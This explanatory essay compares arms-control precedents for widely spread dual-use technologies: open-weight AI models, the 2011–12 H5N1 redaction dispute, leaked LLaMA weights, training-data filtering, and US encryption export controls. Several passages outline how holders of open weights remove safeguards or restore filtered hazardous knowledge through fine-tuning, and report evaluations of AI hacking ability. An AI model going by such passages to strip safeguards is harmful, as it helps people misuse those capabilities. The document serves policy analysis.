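# Arms control precedents for governing dual-use technologies that are already widely diffused

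## What changes once a technology is in wide circulation

In arms control, states agree to limit the development, number or use of weapons. This is easiest while only a few governments hold the weapon. Dual-use technologies, which have both legitimate and harmful uses, present some of the hardest cases when they have spread widely before anyone tries to control them. By then, too many parties hold the knowledge, materials or copies for anyone to recall them. Encryption software, industrial chemicals, pathogens and small arms have all raised this problem, and artificial intelligence now does too, because several companies publish highly capable models that anyone can download.

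### What a developer gives away with the weights

An AI language model is essentially a large file of numbers, called weights or parameters, which are set through a long and expensive process called training. To answer a question, a computer converts the text into numbers, runs a series of calculations on them using the fixed weights, and converts the result back into text. Nearly everything the model can do is contained in that file. If the developer keeps the file on its own servers and only lets customers send in questions, the model is closed. If the developer publishes the file for anyone to download, run and modify, the model has open weights. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) caution against calling this "open source", because developers often withhold the training data and code that outsiders would need to rebuild the model from scratch.

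Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, went from company-controlled access to public release within two weeks. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reported the launch on 23 October 2026. Customers could then reach the model only through Moonshot's own services, until Moonshot posted the weights on Hugging Face, the central public repository for such files, on 4 November, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. For those twelve days, Moonshot could monitor how people used the model, alter it, cut off accounts or withdraw the model. It can still do so on its own servers, but not with copies held elsewhere. Releasing a model's weights permanently ends those options for such copies, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July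 2026 analysis by the UK government's AI Security Institute.

People can run a copy of a released model without the developer knowing. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) downloaded the Chinese company's model from Hugging Face and ran it on its own cloud servers, without using Z.ai's service. If Z.ai had then taken the file down, that would only have stopped new downloads from that page. Anyone with a copy could have uploaded it elsewhere.

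People value open weights for much the same reasons. A hospital or a ministry can run the model without sending its data to a supplier, adapt it to its own work, and rely on it knowing that no supplier can change or discontinue it. UK AISI adds that some safety research, including some of its own, needs access to the weights. Any control on release therefore limits these uses, mostly for people who mean no harm.

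### Knowledge, materials, finished items and skill

People who say that a technology has spread may mean different things. Knowledge spreads when papers, designs or source code circulate. Materials spread when more parties obtain uranium, chemicals or pathogen samples. Finished items, such as rifles, spread by sale, gift and theft. Practical skill spreads as people learn to make the technology work.

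Designs, materials, finished weapons and skill spread at different speeds, and a government that has lost control of one may still control another. A published design is easy to copy but has no effect on its own. Material takes up space and gets used up, so inspectors can count it. A rifle works on delivery and may last for decades, but each additional rifle has to be made in a factory. Skill tends to spread most slowly because much of it is tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and cannot get from written instructions. A newcomer can follow a laboratory protocol exactly and still fail because they don't know to do something that an experienced colleague does without thinking and never wrote down. When a weapon depends on tacit knowledge, a leaked document is therefore less useful for making it than it seems.

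A downloaded model is closest to a finished item, since its user can run it without understanding how it was made. The weights come without the training data and code, so the download doesn't convey most of the know-how of training. Unlike a rifle, however, a model can be copied exactly, at almost no cost, as many times as the holder has disk space for. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) gives the size of Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, as 2.8 trillion parameters, which makes it one of the largest open-weight models ever released. At one byte per parameter, its weights take up about 2.8 terabytes, which fits on a single desktop hard drive.

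Copying a file also leaves the original in place, so an inventory check cannot detect it as it would the theft of a drum of chemicals. Anyone who holds a model's released weights can change what the model does. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a modest amount of new data, produces a derivative model with different abilities or behavior at a small fraction of the original cost. Holders can also remove the developer's safeguards.

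The comparison with skill is the least settled. In hacking, which is done entirely on a computer, a model's weights seem to include some practical skill. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a test in which a model must carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed the attack without human help in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders and was deliberately built with a way in, so the result shows competence only against weak targets. Still, anyone who downloads the model gets that competence without having to learn it. In laboratory work, a model can explain and troubleshoot, but a person still has to do the physical work, so tacit knowledge should remain more of an obstacle than in hacking.

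Anyone who downloads a large model still needs powerful, expensive chips to run it, though this barrier falls with time. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, in August 2025 models small enough for consumer graphics cards matched the best systems from a year or less before.

### How far behind, and how many copies

The strongest models are still closed, so evaluators measure open models by their lag, meaning how many months earlier a closed model reached the same level. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many tests into one index of general capability. UK AISI and CAISI run their own tests, with particular attention to hacking, or "cyber", skills. The source for CAISI's result on the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro is Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

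| Source | Date | What it compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | Open models, general capability | About 3 months on average |
| Digital Watch, on CAISI | Tested April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, general capability | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Best open models since January 2026, general capability | 4 months on average |
| UK AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, cyber | 4 to 7 months |
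| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2, general capability | About 6 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2, cyber | About 4 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | GLM-5.3, cyber | 6 to 7 months |

Half a year is a reasonable working estimate, but it is uncertain and depends heavily on the choice of test. A forum post, *How far behind are open models?*, compares public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions developers have not seen, and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. The post acknowledges that private tests can also overstate the gap, because the people who run them often use outside hosting companies for the open models, and faulty hosting can lower the scores. The trend is also unclear. UK AISI measured a cyber lag of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025, so its July figure showed the gap narrowing, but Epoch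 AI's October figure is at the upper end of UK AISI's range.

Kimi K3 shows how quickly the gap between Chinese and American models can change. Moonshot launched it on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) noted that American policymakers had until then been reassured by estimates that China was six to twelve months behind. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis ranked K3 third in the world that month, but it had dropped to ninth behind newer American models by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). K3's cyber results were weaker than its general ranking from the start. UK AISI and CAISI found that it completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models.

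By late November its successor, K3.1 Pro, was further behind. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported scores on the Artificial Analysis index of 47 for K3.1 Pro and 65 for the leader, Claude Fable 5.2, and cited an estimate that the gap could widen to nine months. Artificial Analysis had recently changed its method, which lowered the Chinese models' scores somewhat, so not all of the 18-point difference reflects ability.

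The lag measures how long a restriction on closed models holds before something equivalent is free to download. UK AISI treats it as time for defenders to prepare. It is a poor measure of absolute danger, because a model that trails by seven months may already be capable of doing damage, and it remains capable however far the leading models advance. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, at roughly $1,000 each.

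There are only rough indicators of how many copies exist. Technically, a newsletter, reports that Alibaba's Qwen models passed a billion cumulative downloads on Hugging Face by March 2026, with 153.6 million in February alone. It also cites the ATOM project, which tracks open models and found that 70% of developers making derivative models between late 2023 and March 2026 built on Qwen. The share of Meta's Llama fell from about 40% to about 10% over the same period. Download counts don't measure how many people or organizations hold a copy, because one company's automated systems may fetch the same file thousands of times, and copies passed from hand to hand are never counted. The true number of holders could be well below the download count or, for a particular model, above it. Recall is impossible because nobody can list the holders.

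### What would count as success

No measure can recall a technology that has already spread, but arms control has rarely had to meet that standard. Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, judge a measure's success by how far it restrains what states develop, build or use. Even the Chemical Weapons Convention, which they count among the most effective agreements, has had violators. They argue that partial success can still protect civilians and stabilize relations between rivals.

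Lamberth and Scharre explain where a measure lands on that spectrum by its desirability and feasibility. Desirability depends on how a weapon's military value compares with its perceived horribleness, which covers cruelty, indiscriminate effect and the power to destabilise. States have widely renounced chemical weapons but kept nuclear ones, which are far more horrible, because nuclear weapons are more valuable to them. Lamberth and Scharre conclude that arms control succeeds most often with weapons that are not especially valuable.

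Whether arms control is feasible depends on whether the rule is clear, whether states can keep it, whether they can check on one another, and how many of them have to agree. States can break a rule by accident even when they mean to keep it. Britain and Germany both held back from bombing cities early in the Second World War, but in August 1940 German aircraft strayed off course and hit central London by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin in reply, and the restraint collapsed. States comply mostly because they fear that a rival will answer a violation in kind. Legal form matters less, since states have broken binding treaties and kept unwritten understandings.

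Lamberth and Scharre think non-proliferation would probably fail for AI because the technology is too general and widespread to "bottle up", though they think states could prohibit some military uses. Open weights make control harder in a way that their account does not fully capture, because it concerns governments and their armed forces. A government can threaten to retaliate against another government, but not against an unknown person who has downloaded the weights, so the mechanism they emphasize most is missing for many of the relevant holders.

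One way to classify arms control precedents is by what each measure targets. A state may restrict publications, materials, finished items, skilled people or particular uses, and this choice largely determines what can go wrong. For AI, the possible targets include training runs, model weights, the chips that run models, the services that host them and users' conduct.

Delaying publication no longer restricts a technology once copies are out, but a law against a harmful use still applies, however old the copy. Some other measures keep working until someone undoes them. Moonshot says it took cybersecurity data out of K3.1 Pro's training. By the company's own figures, reported by Metro Libre, the released version solved 81% of the problems on one hacking test, compared with 90.5% for a version without the restriction. That reduction is small, but every copy has it, at least until somebody trains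 the missing skill back in.

Formal inspection is only one way to observe compliance. Washington and Moscow relied on their own intelligence to check several Cold War treaties, and the bans on landmines and cluster munitions have no formal inspections. An observer has much less to look at with software than with a missile silo. Lamberth and Scharre suggest intrusive inspections, limits on the outwardly visible features of a weapon, or controls on computing hardware. They also note that, with any monitoring, the openness that reassures a rival may show it where to strike.

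A measure to control a weapon needs the cooperation of more governments as the weapon spreads. For open-weight models, whose cooperation is needed depends heavily on whether the weights have been released. Before release, the necessary parties are the developer, the government with authority over it and perhaps the repository. The leading open models come from only a few developers, and the Chinese companies Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba are prominent among them. After release, a measure that acts on the file needs the cooperation of everyone who has kept a copy.

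## Attempts to hold back biology papers that had already circulated

Governments and journals have tried several times to withhold biological research after part of it had circulated. The best-documented attempt concerned two papers on H5N1 bird flu. H5N1 rarely infects people, but about 60% of those known to have caught it by early 2012 had died, and health officials feared that it might start to spread easily from person to person. In 2011 two teams funded by the US government, led by Ron Fouchier at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, showed that modified versions of the virus could pass through the air between ferrets, which stand in for humans in flu research.

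### The bird flu papers of 2011 and 2012

Fouchier announced his result on 12 September 2011 at an influenza conference in Malta. In Scientific American's *What Really Happened in Malta This September*, a journalist who was there put the audience in the hundreds and noted that Fouchier would not give the exact mutations. So flu specialists knew the result was possible before any government stepped in, but only the two laboratories and the few people who had read the drafts had the details of how to achieve it.

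Fouchier submitted his paper to the American journal *Science*, and Kawaoka submitted his to the British journal *Nature*. *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks*, a 2013 Congressional Research Service report for the US Congress, says that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded both teams but didn't know the results were a security concern until they submitted their manuscripts. The government then sent the drafts to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a committee of outside experts.

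On 20 December 2011 officials passed on the board's advice to publish the general conclusions but leave out the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. Officials could not enforce this advice, and the NIH announcement called the recommendations non-binding. The Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013) reprints the announcement alongside an article in which the board's members explained their reasoning. They had been unanimous, and they called their recommendation unprecedented in the life sciences.

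The plan depended on getting the missing details to the people who needed them, such as laboratories watching for dangerous changes in wild viruses, but nobody had built a way to do this. CIDRAP's *With new data, NSABB may revisit H5N1 studies* reported that Bruce Alberts, the editor of *Science*, was surprised to learn of the gap and asked for such a mechanism as part of any agreement to redact. Meanwhile, both journals held the papers, and on 20 January 2012 leading flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in this line of work, which ended up lasting a year.

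In February the World Health Organization (WHO) brought 22 participants to Geneva, where they read the full and redacted versions under tight security. They agreed that redaction was not viable for these two papers. Someone would have to decide who qualified for the details, send them securely to laboratories in many countries and keep them secret afterwards, and the group saw no way to arrange that quickly. The teams had also used familiar methods, so a knowledgeable scientist could work out what was missing. The WHO reported that the group preferred full publication, but this was not unanimous. Paul Keim, who chaired the US board, and Anthony Fauci, whose NIH institute had funded the research, did not support it, according to CIDRAP's *WHO H5N1 study group extends moratorium, calls for full publication*.

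Secrecy also carried a diplomatic risk. Under a 2011 WHO agreement, countries where flu viruses circulate share samples and expect to share in the benefits of research on them. The Congressional Research Service warned that some of these countries might see restrictions on the results as a breach and become less willing to send samples.

The US board met again on 29 and 30 March 2012 to consider revised manuscripts, unpublished data on the virus in the field and a classified security briefing. Its 18 voting members unanimously backed full publication of Kawaoka's paper. They voted 12 to 6 to publish the data and methods in Fouchier's after further revision. According to NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the majority judged that the revised papers would not enable misuse in the near term, that the data could help surveillance, and that withholding them could damage international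 cooperation. The minority thought that Fouchier's paper would enable misuse directly, and doubted that the surveillance systems of the time could make much use of it. The reversal is poor evidence that redaction had failed to do what it was meant to do, because the board never said how much weight it gave each reason, and most members had also come to think the papers less dangerous than they had first believed.

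Kawaoka's paper appeared in May 2012 and Fouchier's in June. *Nature* had commissioned its own risk assessment, which supported full publication. Its editors said they would not consider redacting key details from any future paper.

The Dutch government had a stronger legal tool than the American government. On 7 March 2012, the Dutch health minister told parliament that sending detailed information about the virus outside the European Union required an export permit (CIDRAP, *Dutch export rules could block publication of Fouchier H5N1 study*, 2012). The rule exempted fundamental research, but it was unclear whether that covered Fouchier's paper. Fouchier first planned to publish without a permit, which could have meant up to six years in prison. He then applied for one under protest and received it in late April.

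Erasmus went to court over whether a state may demand an export licence for a scientific paper. A district court ruled for the government in September 2013, but the appeal court in Amsterdam annulled that ruling in the summer of 2015. Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015) explains that the lower court should never have taken the case because Erasmus had applied for a licence and received it. The annulment left no standing ruling on the question after three years of litigation.

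The United States exempts fundamental research from export control only if it is not subject to security review before publication. If an agency makes such a review a condition of funding, the research loses the exemption, and the researchers may then need a licence to share their results with foreign colleagues.

### What delay and missing detail are worth

Critics of this kind of suppression say that it comes too late and draws attention to what it is meant to hide. The bird flu case gives them some support. At the Malta conference, the Scientific American reporter heard terrorism mentioned only in passing, as a comparison. After the government's request for redaction, terrorism dominated the coverage. But Fouchier had told the same audience that this was "a very dangerous virus", so the request was not the only cause of the publicity.

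Defenders of withholding reply that a headline doesn't explain how to reproduce the work. Fouchier said in December 2011 that recreating the virus would take a large team of highly skilled people and specialised facilities, according to Solar Daily's *Scientists fight back in mutant flu research row*. He was arguing that publication was safe, but the same point can support delay, since a less skilled group loses more time over each missing step. The Congressional Research Service agreed that even a reader of the full papers would need additional knowledge and skill.

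Redaction could work only against a fairly narrow group: people skilled enough to use the removed details but not skilled enough to work them out. A well-funded state laboratory could probably reconstruct the details, and an amateur could do little with them. Nobody in 2012 estimated how many people were in between, though much of the disagreement depended on that number. An AI model that is good at filling gaps in a protocol would shrink the group further by helping more people recover what an editor had cut.

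The delay of about six months had one lasting effect. On 28 March 2012 the US government issued a policy requiring its agencies to review research with certain pathogens while it was still under way. This moved the decision to a point before there were results to leak, when agencies could still change a project's design or agree on how to communicate its results. NIH checked 785 projects and marked ten as concerning, which is a manageable number. Seven of the ten were on influenza.

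### Milk, a toxin and old weapons reports

Three other American cases differed mainly in how much information had already spread. In 2005 Lawrence Wein and Yifan Liu of Stanford University modelled a terrorist attack on the milk supply, hoping to persuade the dairy industry to tighten its security. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* had already given journalists advance copies when the US health department asked it not to publish. The department, which had no authority over the journal, called the paper a road map for terrorists. The journal delayed publication for about a month while it listened to the officials' objections, and during that time Wein described his main findings in *The New York Times*. It then published the paper on the grounds that the information was already public.

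Secrecy worked better in the botulinum case of 2013. Researchers at California's public health department reported what they took to be a new type of botulinum toxin, against which no existing antitoxin seemed to work. They published the finding but withheld the genetic sequence until a treatment was available. Because no outsider had the sequence, withholding it kept it from circulating. Other laboratories later showed that an existing antitoxin worked, and the sequence became public. Unlike the H5N1 redaction, the restriction had a clear reason and a condition for ending it. But it also made the danger harder to check, because other scientists could not test the claim without access to the material.

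At the other extreme, the US government began in early 2002 to withdraw more than 6,600 technical documents, many of them declassified reports on making chemical and biological weapons. Until then anyone could order them from government sales services for a small fee. The withdrawal stopped new sales and did nothing about the copies that libraries and private buyers already held. Shea (2006), in *Balancing Scientific Publication and National Security Concerns*, describes classification as the federal government's established way to limit the spread of fundamental research. It works by restricting people whom the government can identify, and in 2002 the government had no way to identify everyone who had bought a report. (It had met a related problem in 1979, when it tried to stop *The Progressive* magazine from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb that drew on public sources.)

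### Managed access

Under managed access, whoever holds sensitive material shares it only with people who identify themselves and explain why they need it. Alberts asked for this in 2012, and *Science* got a working version with *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025). The team tested the software that DNA manufacturers use to check orders for dangerous sequences, and found that some programs often missed harmful proteins that AI tools had redesigned. Before publishing, they worked with the software's makers on a fix, which caught all but a small share of the redesigned proteins.

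The test data posed the same problem as the H5N1 methods, since a list of what screening misses helps both people trying to improve it and people trying to evade it. Wittmann and colleagues sorted their data and code by hazard and placed the sensitive tiers with the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science. This independent body checks each applicant's identity, affiliation and purpose before granting access under a signed agreement. The journal published the argument and results, and screening companies can apply for the rest.

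It probably helped that the team set this up before publication and that the likely users were a fairly small group of screening firms and researchers. The WHO participants had been trying to supply flu laboratories worldwide in a hurry, and no institution was ready to do the vetting. However, a written agreement can't stop an approved user from passing the files on.

Some designs avoid disclosing the sensitive material. SecureDNA, a free screening system, encrypts both the customer's order and its own database of hazardous sequences, then compares them in encrypted form. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* explains that customers can check an order against the database but cannot read it, so nobody can use it as a guide to dangerous sequences.

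Carter and Butchello (2026) extend the idea from data to software in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, written for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security organisation. They propose tiers of access to AI tools that could make it easier to engineer dangerous pathogens. They point out that managed access keeps some people out and also gives the tool's owner a basis for overseeing what approved users do with it. A developer who publishes the weights gives up that oversight, because it is possible only while the tool runs under the owner's control.

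### Taking down model weights

In February 2023, Meta tried managed access for the weights of its LLaMA language models, sending the files to researchers whose applications it approved case by case. About a week later, somebody posted the weights on the message board 4chan as a torrent, which lets people download pieces of a file from one another instead of from a central server. That single leak made vetting the other applicants ineffective, because people could now get the weights without Meta's approval.

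Meta sent copyright notices to Hugging Face and to the code-hosting site GitHub, which removed some of the material, including a project that contained only a script for downloading the weights. The notices worked on companies with an address and a legal department, but they could not work on a torrent, which has no host to notify. It was also doubtful whether copyright protects weights. American courts have treated some computer code as protected speech, although a list of numbers produced by training is a less obvious case.

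Takedowns did put some pressure on people who wanted to follow the rules. Vicuna's developers, who built their chatbot on LLaMA, at first published only the differences between their weights and Meta's, so that users would have to get the original weights from Meta. But anyone with the leaked file could apply the differences to that instead. In July 2023 Meta released Llama 2, the next generation, to anyone who accepted its licence, which removed most of the reason to control the older weights.

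A developer that reconsiders a deliberate release is in a worse position. In April 2024 a Microsoft team published the model WizardLM-2 and withdrew it within about a day because the team had skipped a required test for toxic output. Users who had downloaded the weights put them back online. The licence allowed this, so Microsoft had no grounds even for a copyright complaint.

These episodes resemble the withdrawn weapons reports of 2002 more than the H5N1 dispute. Leaked weights are complete, whereas a redacted paper omits details that the reader must supply, so the argument that missing detail slows people down gives little support to takedowns. Removing a model from the main repository can still reduce casual use and keep some people from downloading it unknowingly. Removal may matter more in the first few hours, before many copies exist, though nobody seems to have measured how long that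 period lasts.

### Leaving the knowledge out of the model

Developers can't retrieve a model's weights after release, but they have more control over the data used to train it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model trained without text about dangerous biology stays ignorant of it after release. Developers usually add safeguards after training, by teaching the model to refuse certain requests or by suppressing what it knows. The knowledge tends to survive, and a few hundred steps of fine-tuning, or fewer, can bring it back.

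O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They first searched the training documents for terms associated with hazardous biology. In one version, they dropped every document with at least two such terms, which removed 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.4% in a shorter final stage. In another, they sent the flagged documents from the final stage to a second program, which restored those it classified as harmless. The filtering increased the computation required by less than 1%.

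To measure the effect of the filtering, they used questions about biology that is related to weapons but not dangerous in itself. Always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46% on the original test, compared with 25% for random guessing. They therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and added a harder format in which the model never saw the choices side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder format, and they showed no visible loss of general ability.

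The team then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material. The models withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times what earlier safeguards had survived, though those safeguards were weak. The whole attack took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, and O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run a hundred steps could probably run thousands more. They expect the obstacle to be finding good data. The hazard-related dataset they used, along with its tests, cost its makers over $200,000 to produce, and actually dangerous material would probably take scarcer expertise to assemble. This is close to the argument for redacting the H5N1 methods, and it has the same weakness, because an expert who can assemble the material has less need of the model.

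Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using hazardous information that a user supplies. The filtered models answered correctly when the researchers gave them a relevant passage. A second safeguard, which disrupts a model's processing of hazardous topics, prevented this, but no combination of defenses withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and supplied text. In another form of managed access, a company could train a closed model without the hazardous knowledge and connect it to a restricted library only for users it has vetted. With open weights, the developer cannot control what a user connects to the model.

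The models were small, weaker than other open models of their size, and tested mainly on multiple-choice questions, so the results may not carry over to much larger systems. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works better for precise facts found in a small share of documents than for general tendencies, such as producing abusive text. Hacking may also be hard to filter out, since it draws on ordinary programming knowledge that no developer would want to remove. That would fit the modest drop Moonshot reported after taking cybersecurity data out of Kimi K3.1 Pro's training, though Moonshot's figures alone aren't enough to confirm this explanation.

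The filter also created a publication problem for the team that built it, because the documents it removed form a sorted collection of hazard-related biology. The team released the models but withheld the collection.

In February 2025 the Arc Institute in California released Evo 2, a model trained on genetic sequences instead of text, with open weights. Its developers left the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of the training data, and in their tests the model performed poorly on such viruses, as they intended. But those genomes are in public databases, and a team led by James Black later reported that further training on some of them restored part of the missing ability. Because the excluded data was free to collect, the obstacle that O'Brien and colleagues were counting on was largely absent.

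Exclusion would work better if the data were also hard to get. Jaime Yassif of the Nuclear Threat Initiative proposes managing access to the very large biological datasets that future models will need and laboratories have yet to generate, with security matched to each dataset's risk. Nobody has settled how broad such a scheme should be. It might cover only data on human pathogens, or it might have to cover much more of biology, in which case far more researchers would have to apply for data they now download freely.

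## How export controls on cryptography worked and why they gave way

The US government also tried to hold back research on cryptography, the science of scrambling messages so that only someone with the right key can read them. Until the 1970s, the armed forces and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, did most of the advanced work. Then academics began publishing their discoveries. The most important was public-key cryptography, which lets two people communicate securely without first agreeing on a secret key.

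An NSA employee warned an engineering society that a Stanford team's talk on cryptography might break export law, but the talk went ahead, according to the National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996). The NSA then asked for a study group, hoping it would recommend legal limits on publication. The group proposed only that researchers could submit papers for review if they wished. The reviews began in 1980, and the NSA requested few changes over the next 15 years or so.

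The government had more success restricting products than papers. *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2000) describes how the government used export controls to limit the use of cryptography after it had failed to limit research. Diffie and Landau both had a stake in the issue. Whitfield Diffie co-invented public-key cryptography, and both worked for Sun Microsystems, a computer company that wanted to sell abroad.

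### From munitions licences to the rule of January 2000

During the Cold War, the United States classed nearly all encryption as a munition. A company that wanted to sell an encryption product abroad had to get a licence from the State Department, which took advice from the NSA. Each licence named the product and the customer, but companies that sold through resellers often didn't know who the final customer was. Approval could take weeks or months, longer than many businesses would wait.

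The Commerce Department ran a milder system for dual-use goods. Its officials had to consider foreign availability, meaning whether the buyer could get an equivalent product from a supplier outside American control. The State Department had no such duty and could refuse a licence even if an equivalent was available elsewhere. The State Department also defined exports so broadly that, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*, the term could cover a researcher discussing new work at an American conference with foreigners in the room.

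The NSA and the Commerce Department made the first major concession in 1992, in a deal with RSA Data Security, a leading maker of encryption software. Products that used either of two RSA algorithms would get quick export approval if their keys were no longer than 40 bits.

Each additional bit doubles the number of possible keys, and so doubles the work of trying them all. A 40-bit key has 2^40 possible values, about 1.1 trillion. A 56-bit key, the length used in the government's Data Encryption Standard (DES), has 2^56, about 72 quadrillion, so it takes 2^16, or 65,536, times as much work to find. Denning (1997), in *Encryption Policy and Market Trends*, reports an estimate by seven cryptographers that a $10,000 machine could find a 40-bit key in 12 minutes. The same machine would need about 18 months for a 56-bit key, though a $10 million machine could find it in 13 hours.

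A 40-bit key was therefore too weak for anything that had to stay secret for long. In early 1997 a Berkeley student broke one in three and a half hours with 250 networked computers. But even weak encryption could have caused the NSA trouble if enough people had used it. Interception equipment has to select messages for recording within a fraction of a second, which is too little time to break even a 40-bit key. While encrypted messages are rare, an agency can record them all. Diffie and Landau argue that it would run out of storage if even a few percent of the world's traffic were encrypted.

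The government also tried to make strong encryption acceptable by keeping the ability to decrypt it. AT&T had announced an encrypted telephone in 1992, and officials feared a mass market in phones that police couldn't tap. In April 1993 the White House proposed the Clipper chip, which used a classified NSA algorithm with an 80-bit key. Under an arrangement called key escrow, federal agencies would hold a copy of each chip's key, split into parts, so that investigators with legal authority could decrypt calls. Officials were willing to let companies export Clipper products, but foreign buyers had an obvious reason not to want phones whose keys were held by the US government. Almost every written comment on the proposal opposed it. The government still adopted it as a voluntary standard in February 1994, but Clipper products sold poorly.

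In November 1996 President Clinton moved control of non-military encryption exports from the State Department to the Commerce Department, which took on some of State's licensing staff and much of its approach. Commerce normally had to consider foreign availability, but Clinton's order removed that duty for encryption. The Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001) quotes his reasoning that exports could harm national security even where comparable foreign products existed. Companies could export 56-bit products for two years if they promised to develop "key recovery", a new name for much the same idea as escrow.

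In September 1998 the government let companies export 56-bit products without that promise. By then many customers wanted 128-bit keys. They saw no reason to accept shorter keys when the longer ones cost no more, even though cryptographers could point out that such a long key was pointless if the rest of the system was weak.

American controls could not achieve much if allies sold the same products freely. The Wassenaar Arrangement, through which 33 countries coordinated their export controls, had let members export mass-market encryption software with keys of any length. In December 1998 American negotiators persuaded the other members to limit this exemption to keys of 64 bits or less. The same agreement removed controls on all products that used weaker keys of up to 56 bits.

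But each member still decided how to apply the agreement. The United States expected the others to tighten their rules. Then reports about Echelon, an American-led interception network, convinced many Europeans that the United States was spying on their companies. European governments had disagreed about encryption. Denmark had no controls, and France had fairly strict ones. Now they agreed that they needed encryption to protect against American eavesdropping.

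On 16 September 1999 Vice President Al Gore announced that the United States would largely stop using key length to decide what companies could export. The new rule took effect on 14 January 2000. After a one-time technical review, a company could sell encryption of any strength to private customers, except in seven countries that Washington listed as supporters of terrorism. If the government didn't respond within 30 days, the company could go ahead. It could also sell ordinary retail products to foreign governments. Equipment for large communications networks stayed under tighter control because those networks were the main targets of American interception. In June the European Union announced that it was ending controls on trade among its members and with close partners. The United States followed in October with similar terms for 23 countries.

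### Counting foreign products

Companies that opposed the controls argued that foreign competitors were already selling products that American companies could not export. Their main evidence was a series of product surveys, the last of which came from George Washington University. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products in the Face of U.S. Export Regulations* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) identified 805 products from 35 countries outside the United States. Earlier rounds had found 570 from 28 countries in December 1996 and 656 from 29 countries in December 1997. At least 167 of the products in the 1999 survey, about a fifth, used algorithms that the team classed as strong, such as Triple DES, which applies DES three times. Britain made the most products, with 139, followed by Germany with 104.

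The survey's funding and methods are reasons for some caution. Americans for Computer Privacy, an industry-backed group that campaigned against the controls, paid for part of the work, and two of the five authors worked for the security company Network Associates. The team posted a request for information on newsgroups and mailing lists, checked trade magazines and buyers' guides, and found most of the new products through web searches. It spent more time adding products than checking old entries, so the total may include some that were no longer on sale. The count is still useful, because even if a large share of the 167 strong products had been discontinued or badly made, a foreign buyer would have had many to choose from.

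A long list of products is weak evidence of how many people used them. Hoffman and colleagues cite a 1996 study by the Commerce Department and the NSA, which found that American software still dominated world markets. Some foreign products were also less secure than advertised. But customers couldn't easily check, so a product labelled as strong could win business from an honestly labelled 40-bit one.

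The controls helped Brokat, a German rival to American software companies. It offered banks stronger encryption than the exported versions of Netscape's and Microsoft's browsers. A US government advisory committee reported in 1998 that Brokat had half of the European internet banking market, though encryption accounted for no more than a tenth of its revenue. Because of the controls, American companies had lost sales of banking software as well as encryption.

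### Printed code and two court cases

Encryption software was also spreading without being sold. In 1991 the American programmer Philip Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email with keys far longer than the export rules allowed. Copies soon appeared on computers around the world. A federal grand jury in San Jose investigated Zimmermann for more than a year, then dropped the case without giving a reason.

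Diffie and Landau suspect that a book was part of the reason. MIT Press had published PGP's source code, the text that programmers write, in a typeface that made it easy to scan back into a computer. The government didn't try to stop the book, which would have required arguing in court that the constitutional right to free speech did not protect a printed work from a university press.

Officials continued to treat paper and disks differently. Philip Karn, an engineer, could export a book of encryption source code but not a diskette containing the same code, even though anyone abroad could type the code in from the book. A federal court in Washington rejected his free-speech claim, accepting that the government was restricting the diskette because of what a computer could do with it, regardless of the ideas it expressed.

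Daniel Bernstein brought a more successful challenge. As a doctoral student at Berkeley, he had written an encryption method called Snuffle and wanted to publish its source code, a set of instructions in English and a paper about it. The State Department told him he needed a licence for all three, although it later dropped its claim over the paper. He sued in 1995.

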